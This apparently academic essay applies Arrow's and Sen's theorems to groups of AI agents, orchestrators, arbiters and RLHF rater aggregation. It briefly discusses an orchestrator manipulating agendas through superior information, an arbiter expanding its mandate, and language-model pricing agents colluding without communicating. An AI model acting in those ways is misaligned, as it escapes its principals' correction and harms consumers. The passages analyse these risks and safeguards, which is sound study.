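Political scientists have argued about a similar inference for decades. William Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) used Arrow's theorem to attack what he called populism, the view that government policy should carry out the will of the people. As Dowding explains, Riker had two main arguments. First, reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and there is no neutral way to tell which is the people's true choice. Second, even with an agreed rule, voters could misreport their preferences and officials could manipulate the agenda,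 so we could not be sure that the result reflected what people wanted.

Riker defended a more modest form of democracy, in which the purpose of elections is to let voters remove bad rulers. He did not conclude that one person should decide. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he named constitutional limits as the main defence against populist excesses. His argument therefore counts against a powerful central authority as much as against populism.

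An obvious objection is that voters may remove good rulers as easily as bad ones if election results are arbitrary. Dowding replies that "arbitrary" does not mean random here, and that elections can still discipline rulers if those who perform badly are more likely to lose office. Patty and Penn report a harder objection from Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, who noted that Riker gave no theoretical reason to think that limits on officials make results less arbitrary.

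Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) is the most detailed reply to Riker. Mackie argues that good voting rules may violate some of Arrow's conditions, especially unrestricted domain and IIA. According to Patty and Penn, more than half of the book concerns cycles, and Mackie tries to show that nearly every published example of a cycle in real politics is mistaken. He also rejects Riker's historical examples of successful agenda manipulation.

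Dowding considers this historical work the best part of the book but points out that it omits a case in which Charles Plott and Michael Levine used the agenda to steer a flying club's choice of which aircraft to buy. Mackie set the case aside as distasteful, but Dowding regards it as a clear example of manipulation and thinks it shows how much a manipulator gains from knowing more than the voters. An orchestrator that sees every agent's ranking, while each agent sees only its own, would have the same advantage.

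If Mackie is right that cycles are rare, an operator who only wants a team of agents to work well has less to worry about. But Ingham argues that the populist principle fails even if cycles are rare, because a principle about legitimacy should also give sensible answers in hypothetical cases. He imagines a fair election with honest candidates and well-informed voters in which, whoever wins, a majority prefers another candidate. If an outcome is legitimate only when no majority prefers an alternative, nobody can legitimately win this election, even though everyone has behaved well. Ingham takes this to suggest that legitimacy depends on the institutions and on whether people follow democratic norms. An authority over several principals would likewise need a fair basis for its power that does not depend on speaking for the group.

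### Saari on the missing information

Donald Saari, whose work List and Pettit drew on, rejects the idea that Arrow's theorem leaves us with either a dictator or a paradox. His *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems* traces the problem to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Arrow assumes that each voter has a consistent ranking, but a rule that considers each pair of alternatives separately cannot use that information.

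The three-plan cycle has the same source as the software reviewers' contradiction. The vote totals would be the same if two agents preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, and the third had the opposite preferences, so pairwise majority voting cannot distinguish consistent agents from those with cyclic preferences.

This also explains why a dictatorship avoids the problem. If a rule copies one consistent agent's preference on every pair, the result must be consistent. The dictator's ranking may still be foolish, because an agent with poor judgement can be consistent.

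Kronewetter and Saari (2008) conclude in *From decision problems to dethroned dictators* that the difficulty comes from ignoring important information about voters' preferences. As a remedy, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, which draws on Saari's work, proposes letting the comparison of two options also depend on how many other options each voter ranks between them.

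Saari's explanation makes the drawback of IIA clear, but it does not show that the condition is worthless. Someone might still want to prevent agent 2 from changing the group's choice between x and z by moving y in its ranking. The explanation does show that appointing a dictator is only one way to get a consistent result.

### Patty and Penn on giving reasons

Patty and Penn think Riker and Mackie both misunderstood the theorems. In their view, Riker was wrong to infer that democratic decisions are meaningless, and Mackie was wrong to play down the conflicts between people's goals. There is often no single best option for a government to find, so it owes people a reason for its choice.

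*The Possible Dream*, Nou's review of their book, summarises their test. A legitimate decision comes with a justification that refers to the principle behind it and to the alternatives. Each step must be consistent with that principle, and the justification must explain why the decision-maker left out some alternatives.

In the three-plan cycle, an orchestrator that chooses x can point out that a majority prefers x to y. But it must also explain why it rejected z, which a majority prefers to x. It could say that z loses to y, but it could defend choosing y or z equally well in the same way. The votes alone therefore cannot justify x over the others. The orchestrator needs another reason, such as a lower cost or a tie-breaking rule that the principals accepted beforehand.

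In the book, Patty and Penn apply this test to real institutions. They find that strict scrutiny, under which US courts demand a close fit between a law's means and its ends, comes closer to their ideal than a more lenient standard that accepts a hypothetical reason. Nou adds that US agencies must defend a decision using the reasons they gave when they made it. An operator could require the same of an orchestrator by having it record its reasons, and the plans it rejected, before it acts.

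Nou points out that the test is limited in an important way because it takes the guiding principle as given and gives no way to choose one. An orchestrator could justify every decision by the principle that agent 1's owner should always benefit. The test would reveal that principle to everyone, but the other owners would need a separate argument to reject it.

### What a central authority needs

If Arrow's theorem does not justify an authority, the authority needs another justification. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) proposes six conditions for giving an AI system a role in government and illustrates each with an existing institution.

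| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The authority has a defensible right to decide, not just superior ability | Risk-scoring software in criminal sentencing |
| Accountability | It must explain its actions and face consequences for bad ones | Central banks |
| Corrigibility | Identifiable human institutions can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictator |
| Non-domination | The people it governs can effectively challenge it | The European Commission |
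| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels cannot handle | National parliaments' review of EU proposals |
| Resilience | The wider system can continue if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 |

Rost treats all six conditions as necessary, so failing one makes a proposal inadequate, although he accepts that no existing institution meets them all perfectly. None of the conditions concerns rankings, so Arrow's dictator could fail all six, and an authority that met them all need not be a dictator in Arrow's sense.

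In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend when sentencing them, but it required warnings about the program's limitations and did not let the program determine the sentence. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes the best forecasts may deserve the most attention without having the right to choose for others.

The Roman office of dictator was far from Arrow's definition, under which a dictator prevails on every pair of options in every profile. The Romans appointed dictators in emergencies, for at most six months, to preserve the constitution rather than change it. Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days in 458 BC. Rost adds that Rome's limits worked only while other people could enforce them, and that emergency powers tend to expand when such checks weaken.

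Rost's main concern is an authority far more capable than the people it governs. A central bank that explains itself poorly can still be held to account, because legislators can compare inflation with the target and replace the bank's leaders. If nobody can evaluate an AI system's decisions, people cannot properly assess its explanations, challenge its choices or tell when to punish it, so checks that normally work independently would fail together. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six conditions: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. He suggests that any workable proposal would need several AI systems to check one another and would have to be limited to areas where people can judge the results.

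One objection is that Rost takes his conditions from democratic theory, so an authority beyond human understanding is bound to fail them. He replies that applying the same conditions to existing institutions gives mixed results, so powerful bodies do not automatically fail them. The conditions also matter less for some groups of agents than for others. A company does not need to prove to its software tools that its orchestrator is legitimate, but it does need to be able to correct the orchestrator and to keep working if the orchestrator fails.

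### An arbiter for deadlocks and emergencies

There is a good case, independent of Arrow's theorem, for a more limited authority. In the example of the engineers Alice and Bob, Alice's agent would fix a security bug first, while Bob's would first reorganise the same files. Arrow's theorem does not apply to only two options, but majority voting produces a tie, so it does not determine which agent should start work.

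If the bug is dangerous, both engineers may prefer either order to a long delay. They then have a good reason to accept an arbiter in advance, even though each knows the decision may go against them. A coin toss would also end the delay, but an arbiter is better if it can judge which order is safer and explain its choice to the engineer who loses.

With three plans, the group could use majority rule and call on the arbiter only when voting produces a cycle. This arrangement still violates IIA, one of Arrow's conditions. Suppose the arbiter responds to the original cycle by ranking y over z over x. If agent 3 then swaps z and x, the cycle disappears and the majority ranking is x over y over z. The group now ranks x above y instead of below it, although no agent has changed its ranking of those two plans.

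The arbiter's powers could grow over time. Rost describes three ways this can happen: people hand over more decisions after early successes, a crisis leads the authority to exceed its mandate, or the boundaries of the mandate are unclear. An operator can reduce these risks by writing the software so that the arbiter can act only after a recorded tie, a cycle or a missed deadline. The arbiter should not set the deadline or decide what counts as a deadlock, because it could use either power to take over ordinary decisions.

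## Dividing authority among the agents

Many decisions concern only one principal, so they need neither a vote nor an arbiter. If Alice and Bob work on separate files, each agent can decide what to do with its own principal's files. Ten principals with one private yes-or-no question each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but nobody has to rank those combinations if each principal answers their own question.

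Dividing authority in this way also protects people from majorities. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your home, you should have them, even if most of the community would prefer white. This argument, like the case for fairness conditions, is strongest when the agents have different principals.

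### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen proved that even a tiny amount of divided authority can conflict with unanimous preferences. The theorem concerns rules that choose one or more of the available options, so the first two of its three conditions are Arrow's, adapted to choices:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule chooses something in every profile.
- *Weak Pareto*: the rule never chooses an option if every agent strictly prefers another available one.
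- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two agents each have the last word over at least one pair of options. If such an agent prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y when x is available.

No rule meets all three conditions. Sen's theorem assumes neither independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) nor a transitive collective ranking, so it still applies to a group that avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up one of these.

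Suppose two assistants have access to a confidential file, but at most one of them may read it. Agent 1's principal would like no AI to read the file, but trusts agent 1 with it more than agent 2. Agent 2's principal wants an AI to check the file and thinks agent 1 would do it better. Agent 1 decides between reading the file itself and neither agent reading it, and agent 2 likewise decides between reading it itself and neither agent reading it.

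| Option | Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking | Why the rule cannot choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: agent 1 reads it | Second | First | Agent 1 prefers n and decides between n and a |
| b: agent 2 reads it | Third | Second | Both agents prefer a |
| n: neither reads it | First | Third | Agent 2 prefers b and decides between b and n |

The three comparisons form a cycle, and the rule has nothing left to choose.

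Every option can also be ruled out when the two agents' pairs have no option in common. Let agent 1 decide between x and y, and agent 2 between z and w. Agent 1 ranks w over x over y over z, and agent 2 ranks y over z over w over x. Agent 1 rules out y and agent 2 rules out w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so weak Pareto rules out x and z. If both agents decide between the same pair, they rule out both options whenever they disagree. To complete the proof for larger groups, let any other agents share the unanimous preferences and let everyone rank any further options last.

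Saari's explanation of Arrow's theorem also fits this theorem. In the file example, the comparisons that the rule uses would be the same if both agents preferred n to a, a to b and b to n.

Sen's own example, about a prudish person, a lewd one and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, has the same structure. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two people's choices are not independent, because at most one of them can read the book. It sketches an alternative in which each agent has a separate world that no other agent can alter.

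Even full independence does not remove the conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose the colour of their own walls. Each prefers pink walls to white ones at home, whatever the other chooses, but cares more about the other not having pink. Both therefore paint their walls pink, although both would prefer that neither did. The argument for merging agents began from the same kind of situation, so supporters of a central authority can cite Sen's theorem as evidence for their side.

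### Trading a right away

If both agents in the file example insist on their rights, agent 1 declines to read the file and agent 2 reads it. Since both would prefer agent 1 to read it, they have a reason to make a deal. According to Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, Allan Gibbard proposed a system that lets people give up their rights and is consistent with Pareto and an unrestricted domain. Agent 1 would give up its right to refuse, because using that right leads to b, which it likes less than a.

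The deal is hard to enforce because once agent 2 has given up its access, agent 1 prefers to leave the file unread. An operator can easily revoke agent 2's permission, but it is harder to check that agent 1 has read the file carefully. The right may also belong to agent 1's principal, in which case the agent needs permission to trade it.

Some theorists object to the idea itself. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, deny that a later model of trade in rights should be called a libertarian solution. But if both principals understand a trade and want it, forbidding it would also limit their freedom.

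### Ignoring preferences about other people's affairs

Another reply is that some preferences should not count. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls a preference "nosy" if it concerns what happens to other people, and private if it concerns only the person who holds it. Agent 1's preference for a over b is partly about what agent 2 reads. If the rule disregards it, the agents no longer unanimously prefer a to b, so the rule can choose b.

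Sen and the economist Kotaro Suzumura developed a more precise version. As Gotoh and colleagues describe it, a liberal person asks the group to count only those of the person's preferences that are compatible with the preferences everyone holds about their own protected matters. Here the protected preferences put b above n and n above a. A preference for a over b is incompatible with them, so a liberal agent would ask the group not to count it. One liberal agent is enough to resolve this case, because weak Pareto applies only when every agent's preference for a over b counts.

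A rule that ignored all nosy preferences would go too far. Stanford's examples of such preferences include not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb, and not wanting an AI system to deceive them. If the confidential file contains the medical records of agent 1's principal, the objection to agent 2 reading it is reasonable, and the mistake was to give agent 2 the final decision.

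*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) limits the rights instead of the preferences. An individual decides only between options that leave everyone else's utility the same, whatever turns out to be true. This kind of liberalism is compatible with a form of the Pareto principle, and the two together require the group to maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with a further condition on how it treats uncertainty. In the file example, however, neither agent would have any rights, because each cares what the other reads. Alice would likewise lose the right to choose the colour of her own walls just when she needs it, because Bob's objection would remove it.

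### Rights as limits on the vote

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974, in a passage that Mezzetti quotes, that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made" rather than being part of a collective ranking. People first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and the group then votes on whatever remains.

Software permissions work much like Nozick's approach. A system can check what each agent may do before an orchestrator compares any plans. In the file example, agent 1 declines and agent 2 reads the file, which leaves nothing to vote on. Nozick's approach gives a definite answer, but both agents prefer alternative a to it. The approach avoids the contradiction by giving up weak Pareto wherever rights apply.

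Later writers made this idea precise by describing rights with a game form, which specifies the actions each person may take and the outcome of every combination of actions. The details of the game form matter. Suppose each assistant either requests the file or does not, and call a result stable if neither assistant could do better by changing only its own choice.

| If both request the file | Stable result |
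|---|---|
| Agent 1 gets it | a: agent 1 reads it |
| Agent 2 gets it | b: agent 2 reads it |
| Neither gets it | None |

In the first case, agent 1 requests the file to keep it from agent 2. In the second, agent 1 cannot block agent 2 this way, so agent 2 reads the file. In the third, agent 1 can block agent 2's request by making its own. Agent 2 then withdraws, which leaves agent 1 with a file it would rather not read. If agent 1 also withdraws, agent 2 requests the file again. Each agent is free not to read the file in all three cases, so the result depends on how a programmer chose to handle simultaneous requests.

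Sen (1999) distinguishes two aspects of liberty. The process aspect is being in charge of one's own choices, and the opportunity aspect is being able to get what one would choose in one's private life. When agent 1 has priority, it controls its own request but ends up reading a file it would prefer nobody to read.

Sen accepts that his original theorem dealt mainly with opportunity, but he argues that focusing only on process does not remove the conflict. *The Liberal Paradox* (1996) discusses several close counterparts of his theorem for rights described as game forms. The wall example shows why these counterparts exist, since Alice and Bob choose freely but end up with a result that both like less than another available one.

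Sen's own solution is to treat neither principle as absolute. People can value both personal liberty and unanimous agreement, so the group needs to know how they would weigh one against the other. Comparing the strength of their preferences is not enough, because Alice's claim to choose the color of her own walls does not depend on her wanting pink more than Bob wants her not to have it. For AI agents, this means asking the principals in advance when a unanimous preference should override their control of their own affairs.

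### Who assigns the rights

Dividing authority also requires deciding which matters belong to whom. Gotoh and colleagues contrast the colour of a person's shirt with smoking in a shared space. Few people would deny that each person should choose their own shirt. But a smoker can claim a right to smoke and a non-smoker a right to clean air, so the group must choose between them.

In 1976 the economist M. J. Farrell proposed that a group treat options as socially equivalent if they differ only in one person's private affairs. The group would choose among sets of equivalent options, and private decisions would determine the choice within the set. In the file example, a would be equivalent to n and n to b, so all three options would belong to the same set and the group would have nothing to decide. Farrell admitted that deciding which matters count as private is a major political question.

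Gotoh and colleagues therefore study how a group could choose which rights its members have. The members rank combinations of an outcome and the procedure that produces it, and a rule turns these rankings into a collective ordering. The rule must respect unanimity and have no dictator, and the rights it selects must give each person control over purely personal matters, whatever preferences people later have. Gotoh and colleagues find the conditions under which such a rule exists. But choosing rights this way is also a problem of aggregation, so dividing authority only moves the collective decision to an earlier stage.

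That can still be an improvement. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that come from a constitution everyone has accepted. Such rights can produce a similar paradox, but if the constitution's drafters chose the protected actions well, conflicts should be rare and do little harm. Alice and Bob could agree on permissions before either knows which files will cause trouble, and would then have less reason to favour themselves.

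### Different models for different groups

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses Arrow's and Sen's theorems to argue for decentralisation. He applies them to the human raters who help to train a model, rather than to a group of AI agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Mishra treats the raters as voters and the answers as options.

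Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can combine the raters' preferences while respecting democratic norms. Two developers could therefore hire raters with the same views and still produce different models. He recommends that developers publish their voting rules or agree on a common one. He infers from Sen's theorem that training cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and that every model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He therefore prefers models built for narrower groups.

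Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem does not work. It uses three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and a neutral statement that the matter is complicated. Rater A ranks the neutral statement first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" third. Rater B ranks "not fascist" first, the neutral statement second and "fascist" third. The rights he describes put "not fascist" above the neutral statement and the neutral statement above "fascist". This is the same as rater B's ranking, and it violates no unanimous preference. To produce the paradox, rater B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and the neutral statement last.

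Sen's theorem supports less than Mishra claims. It shows that a conflict arises in some preference profiles, not that every user loses something in all of them. It also assumes that raters have the right to decide between certain pairs of answers. A rater may have that right over what a personal assistant tells them, but it is much less clear that anyone has it over what a shared model tells millions of other people.

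Most of the relevant replies concern Arrow's theorem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* cites Mishra's argument in a footnote, but treats social choice theory as a source of methods for combining feedback. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that one standard way of learning from comparisons ranks answers by the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking. This holds only if the training can fit any pattern of scores, and the paper considers the Borda count arguably impractical for RLHF. The result still shows that training can combine many raters' views without a dictator, though this method violates IIA. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a research theme the move from a single model of what people want to constitutional and participatory arrangements.

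Dividing users into groups helps only if the members of each group agree more than the whole population does. Making groups smaller is not enough, because Arrow's theorem applies even to a group of two. Somebody must also decide who belongs in which group, and a single classroom assistant may have to serve students from several groups. Even if three family members each had a model that matched their values perfectly, their agents would still have to agree on where the family goes on holiday.

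### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes avoiding aggregation almost entirely. He divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes researchers will solve the first part, and suggests replacing the second with a simulated universe for each person. A superintelligent AI would continually adjust each universe to its user's values, so nobody would have to compromise. Users could undo actions they regretted, and if the AI failed, it would harm only the simulation and its virtual inhabitants.

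Yampolskiy cites Arrow's work as evidence that combining everyone's values may be impossible. That gives him a reason to look for an alternative, but it does not show that his proposal to give users their own universes works. He says the proposal is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be less satisfied. But nosy preferences need not be malicious. Yampolskiy would allow users to be cruel rulers in their own universes, and someone might reasonably object if the inhabitants could suffer.

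The universes would also have to share energy and computing power. Suppose three people vote on how to divide a fixed amount. Under any division, at least one person has a positive share, and the other two would both gain by voting to split that share between them. Majority voting therefore never settles on a division. Yampolskiy acknowledges the problems of allocating resources and of users who might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world.

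Yampolskiy's solution relies on a superintelligent AI that acts as the "operating system" of the physical world. Everyone would depend on this AI for protection and computing power, so it would hold more power than most proposed central authorities. People who want to live together would also still have to aggregate their preferences on a small scale. They could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, with the option of a "divorce", but the shared universe would suit each of them less well than one of their own.

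### Institutions with different powers

Agents in a market can't act in isolation, because they are there to deal with one another. Baronchelli points out that principals can authorise every bargain their agents make without authorising the prices and customs that emerge from all the bargains together. He cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms, each controlling only its own price, came to charge more than the competitive level without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose.

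The evidence on pricing is a good reason to give someone other than the sellers power over the market. Baronchelli proposes dividing that power among different institutions, but the evidence does not show how to divide it, and Sen's theorem applies to institutions as well as to individuals.

Suppose a privacy regulator and a competition regulator must decide who may see a market's records of past offers. The privacy regulator would rather keep the records closed than give auditors access, and it likes publication least. The competition regulator also prefers auditor access to publication, because sellers could use public records to coordinate their prices, but it considers closed records the worst option. If the privacy regulator decides whether to admit auditors and the competition regulator decides whether to publish, the privacy regulator refuses to admit auditors and the competition regulator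 publishes the records, even though both prefer auditor access to publication.

Regulators can solve this problem more easily than Alice and Bob can. Regulators hold their powers for the public's benefit, so requiring them to consult each other or accept a joint decision does not violate anyone's personal liberty. But if they still disagree, someone must decide which regulator prevails.

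## Which of Arrow's conditions to give up

A group that rejects a dictator must give up at least one of Arrow's other conditions: independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a collective ordering, unrestricted domain or weak Pareto. Giving up some of these does much less harm than giving up others, and the amount of harm often depends on whom the agents act for.

### Reasons to keep IIA

The main argument for IIA is that a plan with no chance of winning should not change which plan wins. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example based loosely on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters ranked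 Kasich first instead, Kasich would win, even though no voter had changed how they rank Kasich against Trump.

Agents that write their own plans can cause this problem by accident. If two agents submit slightly different versions of a popular plan, the versions may split its support and let a less popular plan win.

IIA also keeps old comparisons valid. When an agent adds a twenty-first plan to a list of twenty, a rule that satisfies IIA has to compare the new plan with the others, but it doesn't have to redo the 190 comparisons already made.

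In 1963, Arrow added the argument that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this supports a much weaker condition than IIA. When comparing Bush with Gore in the 2000 US election, it made sense to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

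Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, argues that Arrow's case for independence also undermines another of Arrow's assumptions, which Gibbard calls fixity. Fixity requires a single collective ranking to settle every choice, whichever options are available. If only the available options matter, a group could instead make a new ranking whenever those options change. It would then ignore unavailable options, but withdrawing one option could reverse its ranking of two others.

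### The information that IIA excludes

The Borda count, the points rule that one of the three orchestrators used, shows what a group gains and loses by giving up IIA. Suppose five agents use it, again with two points for a first choice and one for a second, and two of them then move z to the bottom of their rankings.

| | Three agents | Two agents | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
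| Before | x over y over z | y over z over x | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| After | x over y over z | y over x over z | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The winner changes from y to x, although no agent has changed how it ranks x against y. This violates IIA, but Maskin would call the change reasonable. The two agents first put z between y and x, which suggests that they like y much more than x. Afterwards they rank y and x next to each other, so their preference is probably weaker. For instance, if an agent's utilities for three plans are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/2 between its first and last choices and 1/4 between neighbouring choices.

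Maskin therefore proposes modified IIA, a weaker condition in line with the remedy drawn from Saari's work: the collective ranking of x and y may depend only on how each agent ranks them and how many options it puts between them. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA together with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality and three further conditions:

- *Positive responsiveness*: if x and y are tied and some agents switch from preferring y to preferring x, x moves ahead.
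- *Ranking consistency*: if separate parts of the group all arrive at the same ranking, without ties, its top option also wins in the whole group.
- *Continuity*: if x ranks at least as high as y in a series of profiles that approach some limit, it also does so at the limit.

Part of the proof explains the five-agent result. In the three-plan cycle, a rule that treats all agents alike and all plans alike must tie x with y. If it put x above y, it would also have to put y above z and z above x. Two-thirds of the agents in the cycle rank x immediately above y, and the other third rank y over z over x. By modified IIA, x and y must tie whenever the agents divide this way. By positive responsiveness, x then needs more than two-thirds of the agents to beat y. In the five-agent example, only 60% of the agents rank x above y, so y wins.

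The Borda count thus compares agents' preferences without measuring how strong they are. One agent that ranks y two places above x cancels out two agents that rank x one place above y. Maskin notes that none of his conditions mentions such comparisons, which arise only when the conditions are combined.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by requiring that small changes in preferences do not affect the rule too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves another finite version, for four or more options. For exactly three options, however, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules that satisfy modified IIA and other sensible conditions but are far from the Borda count.

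A more practical difficulty is that a plan's position in a ranking may not show how strongly an agent prefers it. Maskin assumes that, before anyone knows what the options are, no option is more likely than another to have any particular utility. But all five agents in the example rank z immediately below y, as they might if z were a slightly worse copy of y. In that case, z comes between y and x in two rankings only because it resembles y. An agent that wanted y to win could add such a copy.

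### Protection against spoilers

Maskin says that modified IIA is strong enough to prevent spoilers, but Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, use the same five rankings to show that the Borda count still allows them. Without z, x beats y by three votes to two. Adding z makes y the winner, even though z comes last and a majority prefers x to z.

Maskin disagrees with Holliday and Pacuit partly because they define spoilers differently. Maskin means an option that changes the result when some voters move it from the bottom of their rankings to the top. No ranking here puts z first, so z is not a spoiler in his sense. Holliday and Pacuit's definition is more useful for agents that can add plans to the list, because it covers any losing plan whose addition causes the defeat of a plan that a majority prefers to the added one.

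Holliday and Pacuit also reject IIA, but for a different reason. In the three-plan cycle, two of the three agents prefer x to y. If agents 1 and 3 instead rank x over y over z and agent 2 ranks y over x over z, the votes on x and y are the same, but there is no cycle, so the group can rank x above y. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that a majority may be enough to decide between two options in one profile but not in another, depending on whether the majorities conflict.

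Holliday and Pacuit recommend a rule called Split Cycle, which finds every majority cycle and discards the narrowest majority in each. Suppose three agents rank x over y over z, two rank y over z over x, and two rank z over x over y. The majorities form a cycle, since x beats y 5 to 2, y beats z 5 to 2, and z beats x 4 to 3. Split Cycle discards the 4 to 3 majority, and x wins because no remaining majority prefers another option to it.

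Under Split Cycle, an undefeated plan stays undefeated when a new plan is added, provided a majority prefers it to the new one. In the five-agent example, x wins with or without z. However, the result may not be an ordering. In the original three-agent cycle, all three majorities are equally narrow, so the rule discards them all and the group needs a tie-break. Holliday and Pacuit show that Split Cycle avoids Arrow's impossibility result only by weakening both IIA and the requirement of an ordering.

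Split Cycle is therefore safer when agents can keep adding plans. The Borda count is more useful when the list of plans is fixed, the plans are clearly different, and the group wants positions in the rankings to count.

### Measuring how badly a rule fails

A rule fails Arrow's test whether it violates IIA in one rare profile or constantly. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) replaces this pass-or-fail test with two scores between 0 and 1.

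The stability score measures how little the order of the remaining options changes when each option is removed in turn. It equals 1 minus the ratio of pairs that change order to the largest possible number of changes.

The majority score depends on the pair where the fewest voters agree with the collective ranking. If M, the share who agree, is less than one half, the score is M/(1 − M); otherwise it is 1. A score of 0 means the collective ranking contradicts a unanimous preference.

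In the five-agent example, the Borda count ranks y first, x second and z third. Removing z reverses x and y, while removing x or y leaves the order of the other two unchanged. One of the three removals changes the order, so the stability score is 2/3. Only 40% of the agents rank y above x, so the majority score is 0.4/0.6, which is also 2/3.

Sana and colleagues calculated the scores for 1,070 Scottish local elections. In one ward with five candidates, Renfrewshire Ward 2 in 2022, the scores were:

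| Rule | Stability | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top three | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Most first places | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The stability scores mean that removing each candidate in turn changed the order of two pairs out of a possible 30 under the Borda count and eight under the single transferable vote (which eliminates weak candidates and transfers their votes). A majority score of 0.44 means that, for at least one pair of candidates, only about 31% of voters agreed with the result. Across all the elections, the Borda count most often had the highest scores.

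However, the Borda count was compared with only four other rules, none of which uses pairwise majorities. When there are no cycles or ties, ranking the candidates by pairwise majority gives a perfect score on both measures. Sana and colleagues also doubt that high scores always make a rule fair. They think stability and deference to majorities may suit cooperating agents, but in politics can conflict with giving sizeable minorities a share of representation.

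The Borda count can also be unstable near the top of a ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study benchmarks that rank language models by several measures, such as accuracy and speed, treating the measures as voters and the models as options. On questions about world history, a Borda ranking of 15 models put Claude 3 Opus third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which came last, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

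### Weaker orderings and vetoes

A group can instead keep IIA and ask for less than a full ordering, for example by requiring only strict preferences to be transitive. If the group prefers x to y and y to z, it must still prefer x to z, but it may tie x with y and y with z while preferring x to z. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this weaker requirement is enough to keep the final choice from depending on how an orchestrator divides up a list of plans, and Arrow later gave that independence as his reason for requiring transitivity.

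The weaker requirement blocks a step in the proof of Arrow's theorem. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are together decisive in the three-plan cycle, so the group ranks y above z. In the original proof, a tie between x and z would force the group to rank y above x, which would make agent 2 decisive alone. Under the weaker requirement, the group may tie x with both y and z, so neither agent becomes decisive alone. The proof's splitting of coalitions can then stop at two agents.

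The result is still unattractive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (written in 1969), proves that every such rule is an oligarchy. A fixed set of agents always prevails when its members share a strict preference, and each member can stop the group from strictly preferring any option over one that member ranks higher. In the example, agents 1 and 2 are the oligarchs, and the group is left with their favourites, x and y.

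Treating all agents equally makes every agent an oligarch, so the group prefers one plan to another only if every agent does. With three agents, three plans and no ties in their rankings, there is a single best plan in 24 of the 216 possible profiles under this rule, compared with 204 under majority voting.

A still weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle, which guarantees that at least one plan is unbeaten. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that any rule meeting this requirement, along with Pareto, IIA and positive responsiveness, still gives some agent a veto over every pair of options (summarised in Ferejohn and Grether, 1977, *Some new impossibility theorems*).

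A group that gives up positive responsiveness can avoid individual vetoes by requiring a large majority. Suppose there are m plans and the group prefers one to another only if more than (m − 1)/m of the agents do. A cycle through all m plans has m steps, and every agent with a consistent ranking must oppose at least one of them. At least 1/m of the agents must therefore oppose the same step, which is enough to block it. Shorter cycles are even easier to block.

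With five agents and three plans, this rule requires four votes, so no agent has a veto. With five agents and five plans, it requires all five votes, so every agent has a veto. With 100 agents and ten plans, it requires 91 votes. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, consider such thresholds impractical for many elections.

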